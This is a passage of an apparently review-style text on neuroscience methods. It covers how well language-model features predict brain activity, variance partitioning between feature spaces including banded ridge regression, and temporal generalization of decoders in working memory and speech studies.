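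The team also explained why untrained language models can predict brain activity, which some researchers had read as a sign that the transformer architecture is brain-like. In these experiments, adding an untrained GPT2-XL to two features, sentence length and the sentence's position in the passage, did not improve predictions.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Goldstein and others made a different argument for word prediction in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Using electrodes on the surface of the brain, they found that a word's features could predict activity up to two seconds before the listener heard the word, and that this worked better for predictable words.

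Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found both effects in magnetic recordings of brain activity. They then ran the same analysis on data that couldn't reflect prediction, in one test replacing the brain activity with the sound of the speech. A word's features still predicted the sound that came before it, and in the more natural recordings they did so better when the word was predictable. Neighbouring words are related (after "Sherlock", the next word is probably "Holmes"), so the features of the next word carry information about the current one. A brain that responded only to the current word would therefore produce the same result.

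The effect remained in the sound after removing repeated word pairs, a control from the original study. It also remained after removing from each word's features everything that a linear model could predict from the previous word. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) agreed that the original method can't establish that the brain predicts upcoming words and called for experiments that test causes directly.

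*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Features that used a word's context did not consistently predict the brain better than features that gave each word one fixed vector. Differences in how well a model's layers predicted the brain didn't match differences in how unexpected the layers made the next word, or in how many dimensions their features effectively had. Performance was also fairly stable across layers, unlike in Antonello and Huth's data, possibly because Yang and colleagues averaged activity within 416 large regions, which could hide differences between voxels.

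Very different features can also predict brain activity about equally well. An entry in *Open reviews* (2026) describes work by Singh, Antonello and others, who had an AI model answer 35 plain-language questions about each moment of a story. The answers predicted fMRI activity about as well as a language model's much larger set of features. The answers are easier to interpret, but their predictive success alone is no better evidence that the brain represents them than that it represents the language model's features.

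*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sweeping negative result. It tested language-model features against controls such as random features and features shifted in time. The real features beat a basic baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they never also beat the best control. Simulated data with a known signal passed the same tests, so passing was possible. However, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. Because the features mostly failed to predict activity, the result is weak evidence about studies in which they succeeded.

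### Choosing stimuli that make models disagree

More data of the same kind are an inefficient way to separate models whose features are correlated. Suppose that two models predict responses to a stimulus that differ by Δ, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². If one of the models is right, each measurement favours it by an average log-likelihood of

Δ² / 2σ²

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 920 measurements on average when the predictions differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but about nine when they differ by one standard deviation. Two good models make nearly the same prediction for most random stimuli, so an experimenter can do much less scanning by choosing stimuli for which the predictions differ more.

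In the number simulation, two pairs of neighbouring numbers would do:

| Pair | Decimal digits that change | Binary digits that change |
|---|---|---|
| 59,999 and 60,000 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 17 |
| 65,535 and 65,536 | 1 of 5 | 17 of 17 |

The first pair would evoke patterns that differ more if the voxels encoded decimal digits, while the second pair would if they encoded binary digits. Size can't explain either result, because the numbers in each pair differ by only 1.

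The same approach works for photographs. To separate a model of edges from a model of categories, an experimenter could add domed buildings, which have fewer straight edges than most buildings, and animals behind fences. To distinguish network architectures, Han and colleagues suggest testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's responses, since a network with only local connections should show less of this effect than a densely connected one. Avitan and Golan recommend using a computer to choose each new stimulus to maximise the expected disagreement between the candidate models. Popov and colleagues propose changing the task instead, for example by priming people to attend to some features more than others, and checking whether the predictions of a model based on those features change accordingly.

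*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies a related idea to encoding models of visual cortex. It measures how sensitive eight models are to small, targeted changes in an image and tests whether the models differ more in this sensitivity than in predictive accuracy.

Unusual stimuli aren't always better for distinguishing models. Han and colleagues found that images of textures and noise, which researchers often use to study early visual areas, were less useful than more realistic images for identifying the right network, even for early layers. This may be partly because the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more. The texture and noise images were designed to study how V2 differs from V1, not to distinguish these networks.

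## How is explained variance divided among competing feature spaces?

Variance partitioning divides the variance that two feature spaces explain in a voxel's responses into a part unique to each and a part they share. The two models' separate scores aren't enough to determine this split. If an edge model explains 30% of the variance and an object-category model explains 25%, the variance explained by the category model could fall entirely within that explained by the edge model, or partly or wholly outside it.

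### Fit each, fit both, subtract

The researcher fits three encoding models to the same training data. One uses feature space A, one uses B, and the joint model uses the columns of both tables side by side. After scoring all three on the same held-out data, the researcher subtracts:

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

The first line measures how much the joint model loses if it has to do without A. The third works because adding the separate scores counts the shared part twice, while the joint score counts it once. If the joint model of edges and categories explains 35%, the parts are:

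| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to edges | 0.35 − 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unique to categories | 0.35 − 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Shared | 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 | 0.20 |

With the same separate scores, a joint score of 0.55 would mean that the models explain none of the same variance, and a joint score of 0.30 would mean that categories explain no variance beyond what edges explain.

### Negative shared variance

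Now suppose that A scores 0.10, B scores 0 and the joint model scores 0.15. The part unique to A is 0.15, more than A explains by itself. The part unique to B is 0.05, although B alone explains nothing. The shared part is 0.10 + 0 − 0.15 = −0.05. Papers often draw the parts as overlapping circles, which can't show a negative shared part.

One possible cause is suppression, in which a feature helps by cancelling irrelevant variation in another feature. Imagine a voxel that responds to how light a surface's paint is, whatever the lighting. Feature A is the brightness of the surface in the photograph, and feature B is the strength of the lighting. On a logarithmic scale, brightness is a sum:

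A = paint + lighting

B = lighting

If paint and lighting are unrelated, B alone predicts nothing. A predicts the response imperfectly because brightness also changes with the lighting. The joint model can subtract B from A to recover the paint. If paint accounts for 15% of the voxel's variance, and lighting has half as much variance as paint, then A, B and the joint model score exactly 0.10, 0 and 0.15, so the shared variance is −0.05. Suppression is a real property of the features and the responses, so this negative value would remain with unlimited data.

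Estimation error can produce the same numbers. If the true scores were 0.12, 0.02 and 0.13, the shared part would be 0.01, and an error of 0.02 in each score could turn it into −0.05. Overfitting in the joint model lowers the joint score, which shrinks the unique parts, sometimes below zero, and inflates the shared part. To tell suppression from chance, researchers can check whether the negative shared value recurs in new data.

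de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, treated negative parts as error. They moved each voxel's scores by the smallest amount, in terms of squared changes, that left no part below zero. In simulated data, this made the estimated parts more accurate. Applied to the example, it would change the scores to about 0.117, 0.017 and 0.133, so the shared part would be zero. But if the paint explanation were true, the correction would hide a real effect and cut A's unique part from 0.15 to 0.117.

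### More than two feature spaces

With *k* feature spaces there are 2ᵏ − 1 parts, one for every combination of spaces, and the full analysis needs as many fits. That is 3 for two spaces, 7 for three, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The parts also become harder to estimate. The variance that three spaces all share is

R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A and B) − R²(A and C) − R²(B and C) + R²(A, B and C)

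so the errors in all seven scores affect it.

Researchers who only want the unique parts can fit the full model, then refit it with one space left out at a time, which takes *k* + 1 fits. Another shortcut is to compare one space with each of the others in turn. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* compared contextual features, which capture the meaning of words in context, with each of four other feature spaces. In every pair, the shared part was smaller in the cerebellum than in the cortex, and the contextual features explained a lot of variance that the other space couldn't. Comparing pairs can't rule out that the four other spaces together would explain more of that variance.

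### Why one ridge penalty can distort the split

Many feature spaces are too large to fit without a penalty on the weights, and ridge regression normally applies the same penalty to every feature. This can bias how explained variance is divided between a small feature space and a large one. The large space needs a strong penalty to avoid overfitting, but that penalty also shrinks the small space's weights more than necessary.

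For example, suppose that there are 1,000 training stimuli and that all features are uncorrelated. The small space has one feature, which accounts for 10% of the variance. The large space has 430 features, which together account for 20%, and the rest is noise. The two spaces share nothing, so the shared part should be zero. With the best possible penalties, the expected scores are:

| | One penalty for all features | One penalty per space |
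|---|---|---|
| Small space alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large space alone | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Unique to small space | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Unique to large space | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shared | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The best single penalty roughly halves every weight in the joint model. This lowers the joint score and creates shared variance between unrelated features. With separate penalties, the shared variance is slightly negative, because accounting for one feature space leaves less noise when the model estimates the weights of the other.

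Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty. For two spaces, it minimises

‖*u* − *F*₁*w*₁ − *F*₂*w*₂‖² + λ₁‖*w*₁‖² + λ₂‖*w*₂‖²

and chooses λ₁ and λ₂ by how well the model predicts data left out of the fit. Nunez-Elizalde and others introduced the method for voxelwise models in 2019, and Dupré la Tour and others developed it further in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (2022). As the title suggests, the method can also select feature spaces, since a very large penalty effectively removes a space from the model.

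A ridge penalty acts as a prior on the weights, so banded ridge regression in effect estimates how strongly a voxel expresses each feature space, whereas ordinary ridge regression fixes the relative strengths in advance. The disadvantage of banded ridge is the size of the search for penalties. With 20 candidate penalties per feature space, an exhaustive search covers 20 options for one space, 8,000 for three and 3.2 million for five.

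The bias isn't always large. De Heer and colleagues also tried a joint model that preserved the shrinkage from each separate fit, and the results were similar to those with a single penalty. They reported the single-penalty results because that method tended to give smaller errors in the partition.

### Three explanations of scene-selective areas

Three areas of the human brain respond more to pictures of places than of objects: the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area. Researchers have variously proposed that these areas represent simple image statistics, spatial layout or the kinds of things in a scene. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, compared three feature spaces, one for each proposal.

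The first feature space was Fourier power, which measures how much fine and coarse striping an image has at each of four orientations. Including total power, it had nine features. The second had five features, one for each range of distance from "closeup" to "far away", based on how far away three people judged the main content to be. The third had 19 features for the presence of things such as birds, vehicles, sky and parts of buildings.

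Four people viewed 1,386 photographs in the scanner. The researchers fitted the models to responses to 1,260 of the photographs, each shown twice, and tested them on responses to the other 126, each shown 12 times. The largest joint model had only 33 features, so they could use ordinary least squares and avoid the problem of regularization penalties. They scored each model by the squared correlation between its predictions and the measured responses, divided by the noise ceiling.

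All three models predicted activity well in all three scene areas. The category model did best in two of them, and in the retrosplenial complex its lead over the distance model wasn't significant. But variance partitioning showed that most of the variance explained by any of the models was shared by all three. Only the category model explained any variance that the other two couldn't.

The partition was more decisive in two better-understood areas. In V1, only Fourier power explained unique variance, even though the fitted category weights seemed to show a preference for fruit and vegetables, which is implausible for an early visual area. In the fusiform face area, only the category model explained unique variance.

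Features from different spaces had a mean absolute correlation of only 0.11. Some features that mattered to the scene areas were more strongly correlated, such as "sky" and one of the far-distance ranges, at 0.39. Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels to test whether such correlations were enough to produce shared variance. The models shared most of the variance when the simulation used weights fitted to real scene-area voxels, but each model explained some unique variance when the weights were fitted to random noise. The amount of shared variance therefore depends on which features the voxels respond to, as well as on the stimuli.

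Categories had the highest scores and the only unique variance, but Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for choosing among the three hypotheses, partly because the models' ranking varied between participants. Their caution also seems right because five ranges are a crude measure of distance, and labels such as "sky" and "furniture" may carry finer information about it. Some of the variance unique to categories could then be due to distance.

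### From sound to meaning

de Heer and colleagues used the same approach to study how the brain gets from the sound of speech to its meaning. Seven people listened to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a radio programme in which people tell true stories from their lives. Ten stories of 10 to 15 minutes served as training data, and the test data came from another 10-minute story, which each person heard twice.

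The spectral feature space had 80 features for the sound's power at different frequencies. The articulatory space had 22 features for how a speaker produces each speech sound, such as whether it uses both lips. The semantic space had 985 features, based on how often each word in the stories appears near each of 985 common words in a large collection of text. Each feature entered the model at four delays, to allow for the lag in the fMRI signal. The semantic model therefore had 3,940 weights per voxel but only 3,737 training time points, so fitting it required a penalty on the weights.

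The correlations between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise, were as follows in the left hemisphere:

| Region | Spectral | Articulatory | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Broca's area | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Cortex outside the speech areas | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In auditory cortex, the three models appeared to perform about equally well, but the partition showed that the spectral and semantic models shared little of the variance they explained. The articulatory model shared most of its explained variance with one or both of the others.

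The parts also had a consistent spatial order relative to the crest of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the brain. Spectral features explained the most unique variance 10–30 mm inward from the crest. Articulatory features, alone or in combination, explained the most around the crest, and semantic features explained the most unique variance 5–40 mm outward. The average locations of the three unique parts followed this order in both hemispheres of all seven people, which would be hard to explain by chance or by errors in individual voxels.

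Semantic features explained unique variance inside auditory cortex, which was surprising. Voxels there differed in the kinds of words they preferred about as much as voxels in other regions of the same size. If the semantic features had been tracking attention or arousal, because emotional passages made people listen harder, the voxels should have preferred the same kinds of words. De Heer and colleagues pointed out that features they hadn't tested, such as intonation, could still explain the result.

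A feature space's unique share of the explained variance can depend heavily on which competing feature spaces are included, and it can disappear when researchers add a better description of the stimulus. *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech* argues that the success of models based on speech sounds may come from simpler properties of the sound.

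### Do language models predict more than word rate and position?

A language model's features contain information about almost everything in a text, including how long a sentence is and where it comes in a passage. Feghhi and colleagues asked how much of a trained model's success such simple features could explain. They used banded ridge regression to compare their small feature spaces fairly with the 1,600 features of GPT2-XL.

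They returned to the same two reading experiments, which had 384 and 243 sentences, and held out whole passages for testing. They built up a model from simple features to complex ones. The scores are percentages of variance explained, averaged over voxels and people:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34 | 3.14 |
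| Plus one fixed vector per word | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| Plus word senses and syntax | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| Plus GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

In the second experiment, sentence length, position and fixed word vectors predicted activity better than GPT2-XL did. Adding GPT2-XL to all the simpler features improved the score by 0.51 percentage points in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second.

Feghhi and colleagues also calculated the percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variance that was not unique to it. In the example of edges and categories, this would be 0.20/0.30, or 67%, for the edge model. For GPT2-XL it was 81% and 90% when the competitors were sentence length, position and word vectors. The word vectors came from another language model, but replacing them with vectors from an older method, GloVe, made little difference.

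The results were worse for GPT2-XL in two other datasets. In one, people read isolated sentences while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain, and a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the variance GPT2-XL explained. In the other, people listened to stories in the scanner, and GPT2-XL was no better than chance in any of 60 regions after correction for multiple tests.

The team extended this work to a wide range of models and methods in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and their co-authors report that position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) perform competitively with trained language models. They also found that how researchers extract activations from a language model can favour some types of model over others.

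Samuel Nastase, who uses language models to study the brain, reviewed the 2025 preprint in *Open reviews*. He agreed with the criticism of random splits but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Many studies had already split their data properly, and many fMRI studies had included controls such as word rate since at least 2016. One study that Nastase worked on put word rate, speech sounds and silence in a separate band of a banded ridge regression.

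Nastase also questioned how far results from these datasets would generalize. They were small, and two of them used short passages or isolated sentences. A 2022 study by Caucheteux and King, with fMRI from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95, had found the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity that disappeared in the reanalysis. Another objection was that the team replaced negative R² values with zero before averaging, to limit the influence of noisy voxels. This can hide failures of prediction. If one voxel scores 0.10 and another −0.10, their average changes from 0 to 0.05.

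The two sides agree on a lot. Feghhi and colleagues had acknowledged that language models might have a much larger advantage in datasets with more recordings per person. The preprint's abstract described analyzing a wide range of neural datasets, while the published abstract specifies three and says that many studies avoid the problems. The evidence is strong that simple features explain most of GPT2-XL's success in these datasets, but it can't show how much they would explain in hours of recordings of natural stories.

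Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persisted with fewer dimensions and a different similarity measure. But they depended on the models having positional encoding, which represents where each word is. This could mean that position itself drives the correlations, or that the models need word order to represent meaning properly.

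### What unique variance doesn't show

A reasonable way to test whether the more complex features add anything is to assign the shared variance to the simpler hypothesis and credit the complex one only with its unique part. But this doesn't show which features the responses depend on. In the electrode recordings, for example, Feghhi and colleagues note that the strong position signal probably reflects the brain building up the meaning of a sentence. Activity that grows as the meaning builds up will follow word position, even if no neuron encodes position itself.

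A calculation shows how little the partition can reveal about the source of shared variance. Suppose that features A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and that the stimulus accounts for 30% of a voxel's variance. The voxel might respond to A alone, to A and B equally, or to a third variable, C, of which A and B are both imperfect measures. With unlimited data, the parts would be:

| The voxel responds to | Unique to A | Unique to B | Shared |
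|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.243 |
| A and B equally | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.270 |
| C only | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.256 |

In the first case, B doesn't contribute to the response, yet most of the variance is shared. In the second, both features contribute, but each has a smaller unique part than A has in the first. In the third, the voxel responds to neither feature, but real data would make this case nearly indistinguishable from the second. A small unique part therefore isn't evidence that a feature is unimportant, and a positive one isn't evidence that the voxel responds to that feature rather than to something related. As with any encoding result, even a large unique part wouldn't show that the brain uses the feature.

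To find out where shared variance comes from, researchers need stimuli that separate the correlated features. Lescroart and colleagues describe how Nasr and Tootell did this for Fourier power. In the parahippocampal place area, images dominated by horizontal and vertical stripes evoked stronger responses than images dominated by diagonal ones, even when the images contained only simple shapes. Distance and object category can't easily explain that difference. Yet Fourier power explained no unique variance in the same area when people looked at natural photographs. Lescroart and colleagues suggest that correlations among the photographs' features may have made a unique effect look shared, or that the effect found with artificial images may not carry over to natural ones.

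## Does a decoder trained at one moment work at another?

The brain's response to a photograph or a word unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, but many of the analyses described so far reduce it to one number per channel. Electrodes and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, can track the response from moment to moment. This lets researchers test whether a code keeps the same format for as long as the information lasts. King and Dehaene (2014) describe a method for this, called temporal generalization, in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*.

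### One decoder for every moment

Suppose an experimenter plays either sound A or sound B on each trial. The analysis has four steps:

1. Line up the trials at the start of the sound and cut the recording into short time windows.
2. For each window, train a linear decoder to tell A from B using only the activity in that window.
3. Test every decoder on every window, using trials that were left out of the training.
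4. Enter the scores in a square matrix, with a row for each training time and a column for each test time.

With 100 windows, this gives 100 decoders and 10,000 scores. The scores on the diagonal, where the training and test times match, show when the information is linearly decodable. The other scores show whether the weighted sum that works at one time also works at another.

For two categories, King and Dehaene prefer to score decoders by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the decoder's output is higher for a random A trial than for a random B trial, so guessing gives 0.5. Percentage correct can mislead because overall activity rises and falls. If a decoder normally gives about 1 for A and −1 for B, and a general rise in activity adds 5 to every output, the decoder will call nearly every trial A and get half of them right. The AUC would not change, because the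 outputs would still separate the sounds as well as before.

King and Dehaene simulated several kinds of activity to show what the matrix looks like for each:

| Simulated activity | Matrix |
|---|---|
| One pattern that lasts | Filled square |
| A chain of different, brief patterns | Diagonal band |
| A pattern that disappears and returns | Patches above chance away from the diagonal |
| A pattern that reverses | Patches below chance |

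The first three had indistinguishable scores on the diagonal, so ordinary decoding at each time could not have told them apart.

Real recordings show some of the same shapes. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, compared two brain responses to surprising sounds. If the early response is a prediction error, it should pass through several brain areas in turn, whereas a late response that updates working memory should be sustained. During MEG recording, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Decoders could distinguish the two cases from about 100 to 400 ms after the fifth sound, but each decoder worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal band. The late response to rare melodies gave a square.

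### A code that rotates

A two-channel example shows how a decoder can fail while the information remains. Let *s* be 1 for sound A and −1 for sound B. Early on, only channel 1 distinguishes the sounds, so the noise-free responses are (*s*, 0). Later, the coding direction has turned by an angle θ, and the noise-free responses are (*s* cos θ, *s* sin θ). Each channel has independent noise with a variance of 1.

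The early decoder reads only channel 1, so its signal at the later time is *s* cos θ. A decoder trained at the later time weights the channels by cos θ and sin θ, so its signal is *s*(cos²θ + sin²θ) = *s*. At any angle, it is as accurate as the early decoder was at the early time. The last column of the table is for a compromise decoder whose weights point halfway between the two coding directions.

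| Angle θ | Signal that transfers | Early decoder, tested late | Late decoder, tested late | Compromise decoder, tested at either time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | *s* | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 60° | 0.5*s* | 69% | 84% | 81% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% | 84% | 76% |
| 120° | −0.5*s* | 31% | 84% | 69% |
| 180° | −*s* | 16% | 84% | 50% |

At 90 degrees, the early decoder performs at chance. At 180 degrees, it is wrong 84% of the time, which is as informative as being right 84% of the time. King and Dehaene describe a similar case from Carlson and others, in which decoders trained to find an image's position when it appeared scored below chance when it disappeared. King and Dehaene list the cause of such reversals as an open question.

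Failed transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a downstream neuron may still be able to use one fixed set of weights at both moments. At 90 degrees, the two specialised decoders don't transfer at all, but the compromise decoder, which adds the two channels, is right 76% of the time at both moments. Among the angles in the table, only a complete reversal rules out a fixed set of weights.

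A rotation leaves the second-moment matrix unchanged, so a researcher who applied RSA or PCM to each time point separately would conclude that the representation had not changed.

### Working memory in prefrontal cortex

According to a classic theory, the brain remembers an item for a few seconds by keeping the neurons that responded to it active. If so, a decoder trained while the item is visible should still work after it disappears.

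Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, using recordings of 627 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, one of three cues appeared for half a second to indicate which picture was the target. After a delay of 400–800 ms, the monkey saw up to three other pictures and then the target, to which it had to move its eyes. The researchers trained decoders to identify the cue from 50 ms of activity at a time.

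A decoder trained 100–150 ms after the cue appeared worked only between about 100 and 200 ms. One trained at 200–250 ms worked for longer but fell to chance before the cue disappeared. Decoders trained and tested at the same time peaked at around 230 ms and stayed fairly accurate into the delay, so the information was still present. The code had stabilized by 400–450 ms, and decoders trained from then on transferred well to the delay. The matrix therefore changed from a diagonal band at early times to something closer to a square at later ones.

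None of these decoders could identify the target from the response it evoked, so the delay activity did not look like an early copy of that response either. Stokes and colleagues propose that the cue temporarily changes how the network responds to later pictures, perhaps by altering the strength of synapses. Consistent with this, a neutral picture that was never a target evoked different patterns depending on the cue. But the researchers measured firing, not synapses, and they note that other mechanisms could have the same effect. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* uses mathematical analysis and simulated networks to give a different kind of explanation, in which changing codes arise from the best way to load a stimulus into memory. Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex confirmed a key prediction of this account.

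Other experiments found stable codes alongside the changing ones. In 2017, Murray and others analysed hundreds of prefrontal neurons from monkeys that had to remember either a location or the frequency of a vibration. Individual neurons' activity varied a lot over time. Yet the population had a stable subspace, a small set of weighted sums of the neurons' activity in which the code for the remembered stimulus stayed the same through the cue and the delay.

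*Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* reports a stable subspace even though a distractor changed the code. Two monkeys remembered the location of a red square for a second, saw a green distractor square somewhere else, and waited another second before looking at the remembered location. In 256 lateral prefrontal neurons, temporal generalization showed that the code after the distractor differed from the code before it.

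A stable subspace is less surprising than it sounds, because one can be found even when no pattern of activity lasts. Suppose a code passes through 16 patterns of equal strength, all at right angles to each other, and each can be decoded with 84% accuracy. A decoder that adds up the 16 sets of weights will be right about 60% of the time at every moment. A stricter test is to fit the decoder on some stretches of time and try it on others. In this example, the decoder would be at chance on the stretches it wasn't fitted to, whereas a decoder fitted to a direction that persists would still work.

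In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) studied four monkeys doing variants of a task in which the animal looks towards a remembered location. The code changed as the monkeys saw the stimulus, stored it and responded, but its representational geometry (the pattern of distances between conditions) stayed stable throughout, as it would if the code had rotated. The code changed partly because different neurons carried the information at different times, and partly because individual neurons changed their preferences.

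Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Stokes and colleagues point out that a monkey that has to look at a remembered location can start preparing the movement immediately, and that prefrontal neurons in such tasks tend to prefer the same locations throughout. Their own monkeys had to remember an arbitrary rule. However, Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018) also used remembered locations in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, and found that the stable code during the delay was reversed relative to the code during the cue. Any fixed linear readout will do worse across both periods the more complete such a reversal is.

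### How the brain keeps speech sounds apart

A changing code could be useful in speech, where new sounds arrive before the brain has finished processing earlier ones. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) recorded MEG from 21 people listening to two hours of stories containing 50,518 phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. They first removed the part of the signal that loudness and pitch could predict, then decoded 14 phonetic features, such as whether a sound uses the voice.

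These features were decodable for about 300 ms, while the average phoneme lasted only 78 ms. So the recordings carried information about several sounds at once. But each decoder worked for only about 80 ms, roughly the length of one phoneme.

The rotating code shows how this could prevent confusion. If the code rotates 90 degrees during each phoneme, the newest phoneme is in channel 1 and the previous one is in channel 2. With a fixed code, both phonemes would add to the same channel, and a 1 followed by a −1 would cancel out.

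The brain could also keep sounds apart by using a separate pattern for each position in a word. To test this, Gwilliams and colleagues trained a decoder on the first phonemes of words and tested it on the second, third, last and second-to-last. It worked in all four positions, so the code can't be entirely specific to position. Its noise-adjusted explained variance, though, peaked at 71% for first phonemes and at only 23–37% for the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether part of the code depends on position or whether first phonemes resemble each other in other ways.

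They could also use the pattern a phoneme evoked to estimate how long ago the phoneme began (the estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the true times). In principle, the brain could use this information to distinguish "pets" from "pest". But any response that changes shape in a regular way would give a similar result, so the result doesn't show that listeners use the information.

Decoders were typically right only 51–52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their results were statistically significant because there were so many phonemes. Phonetic features could also be decoded from the sound's frequency spectrum for about 280 ms, almost as long as from the brain, so the long decoding window alone doesn't show that the brain keeps information about a sound after it has ended.

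Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, extended the analysis to 54 features, from speech sounds to meaning, in overlapping data. They compared how long each kind of feature was decodable with how long a single decoder kept working:

| Features | Decodable for | One decoder works for |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 184 ms | 64 ms |
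| Word form | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| Lexical–syntactic (such as "noun") | 536 ms | 224 ms |
| Syntactic operation (such as closing a phrase) | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Syntactic state (such as depth in the sentence) | 1,250 ms | 1,600 ms |

Gwilliams and colleagues conclude that codes for more abstract features change more slowly. The table mostly fits this conclusion, though word form is out of order. The last row doesn't fit a changing code, since a single decoder worked for longer than the feature was decodable. The researchers advise caution about syntactic state because its value changes little from one word to the next.

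They compare their proposed scheme to rotary position embeddings, which some language models use to track word order by rotating vectors according to position. They haven't tested how close the resemblance is.

### Signal strength, timing and noise

A matrix can change shape without any change in the coding direction. Suppose the direction is fixed but the signal is four times as strong at one moment as at another, with strengths of 2 and 0.5. With limited training data, each decoder's weights also contain a random error. If this error has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the signal, the scores are:

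| | Tested at the strong moment | Tested at the weak moment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the strong moment | 96% | 67% |
| Trained at the weak moment | 81% | 59% |

The first decoder's accuracy drops from 96% to 67% at the weak moment, but this isn't a failure to transfer, because it still does better there than the decoder trained at that moment. Accuracy also differs between the two directions of transfer, although the code is the same. King and Dehaene found an asymmetry too when they simulated slowly rising activity, but in their simulation the decoders trained on stronger signals transferred better. An asymmetry is therefore a reason to check signal strength before concluding that the code changed.

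In this example, a change in direction can push a transfer score below both diagonal scores, but a change in strength cannot. A drop below both is therefore much better evidence of a changed code than a drop below only one. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* uses this kind of off-diagonal reduction as a statistical measure and treats stable and dynamic codes as the ends of a continuum.

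Timing that varies between trials has the opposite effect, making a changing code look stable. If a chain of brief patterns starts earlier on some trials than on others, a decoder trained at any one moment learns a mixture of several patterns. When King and Dehaene simulated this, the resulting matrix was blurred in both directions.

Variable timing can even produce a full square when nothing persists. Suppose a neural population expresses a remembered item in short bursts that take up a third of the delay, at random times. If decoding is 84% accurate during a burst and at chance otherwise, a decoder trained at any moment will score about 61% at every other moment. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific neuronal ensembles support working memory* examined single trials from large groups of simultaneously recorded prefrontal neurons and found that information about the remembered item did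 not persist in their spiking. To detect bursts, researchers can check whether a decoder gets the same trials right at one moment and shortly afterwards. They can also align the trials to a different event, such as the monkey's response, to see if the blur shrinks.

Slowly changing noise can make a decoder appear to work at another time if it is tested on its own training trials. With more channels than trials, a decoder can fit even arbitrary labels, and it will still appear to work 50 ms later if the noise has barely changed. King and Dehaene therefore insist on testing with new trials, both when the training and test times match and when they differ. Neighbouring trials also share noise that drifts over minutes, so holding out whole blocks of trials is safer.

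In continuous speech, relations between neighbouring words could also affect the matrix. Gwilliams and colleagues (2025) checked this by simulating MEG responses to the stories used in their experiment. The simulation produced a diagonal band when responses moved to new sensors every 50 ms, but not when they stayed in the same sensors, whether they were short or long. For every level except syntactic state, features were decodable for about as long as the simulated response lasted, so the timing of the words probably doesn't explain the main result.

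### Comparing encoding weights over time

An encoding model can separate a change in strength from a change in direction more directly. At each time *t*, the researcher regresses every channel's response on the stimulus variable and collects the weights, one per channel, in a vector *w*(*t*). The vector's length is the strength of the signal, and its direction is the coding direction. Decoder weights don't work for this because, as in the heartbeat example, they also depend on the noise, which can change while the code stays the same.

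Noise in the estimated weights makes two vectors look less alike than they are. To correct for this, the researcher can estimate the weights separately from two halves of the trials and compute

similarity = *w*₁(*t*)·*w*₂(*t*′) / √[*w*₁(*t*)·*w*₂(*t*) × *w*₁(*t*′)·*w*₂(*t*′)]

where the subscripts stand for the two halves. In the example of strong and weak moments, the true weight vectors have lengths of 2 and 0.5 and point the same way, so the similarity is 1/√(4 × 0.25) = 1. For the rotating code it is cos θ.

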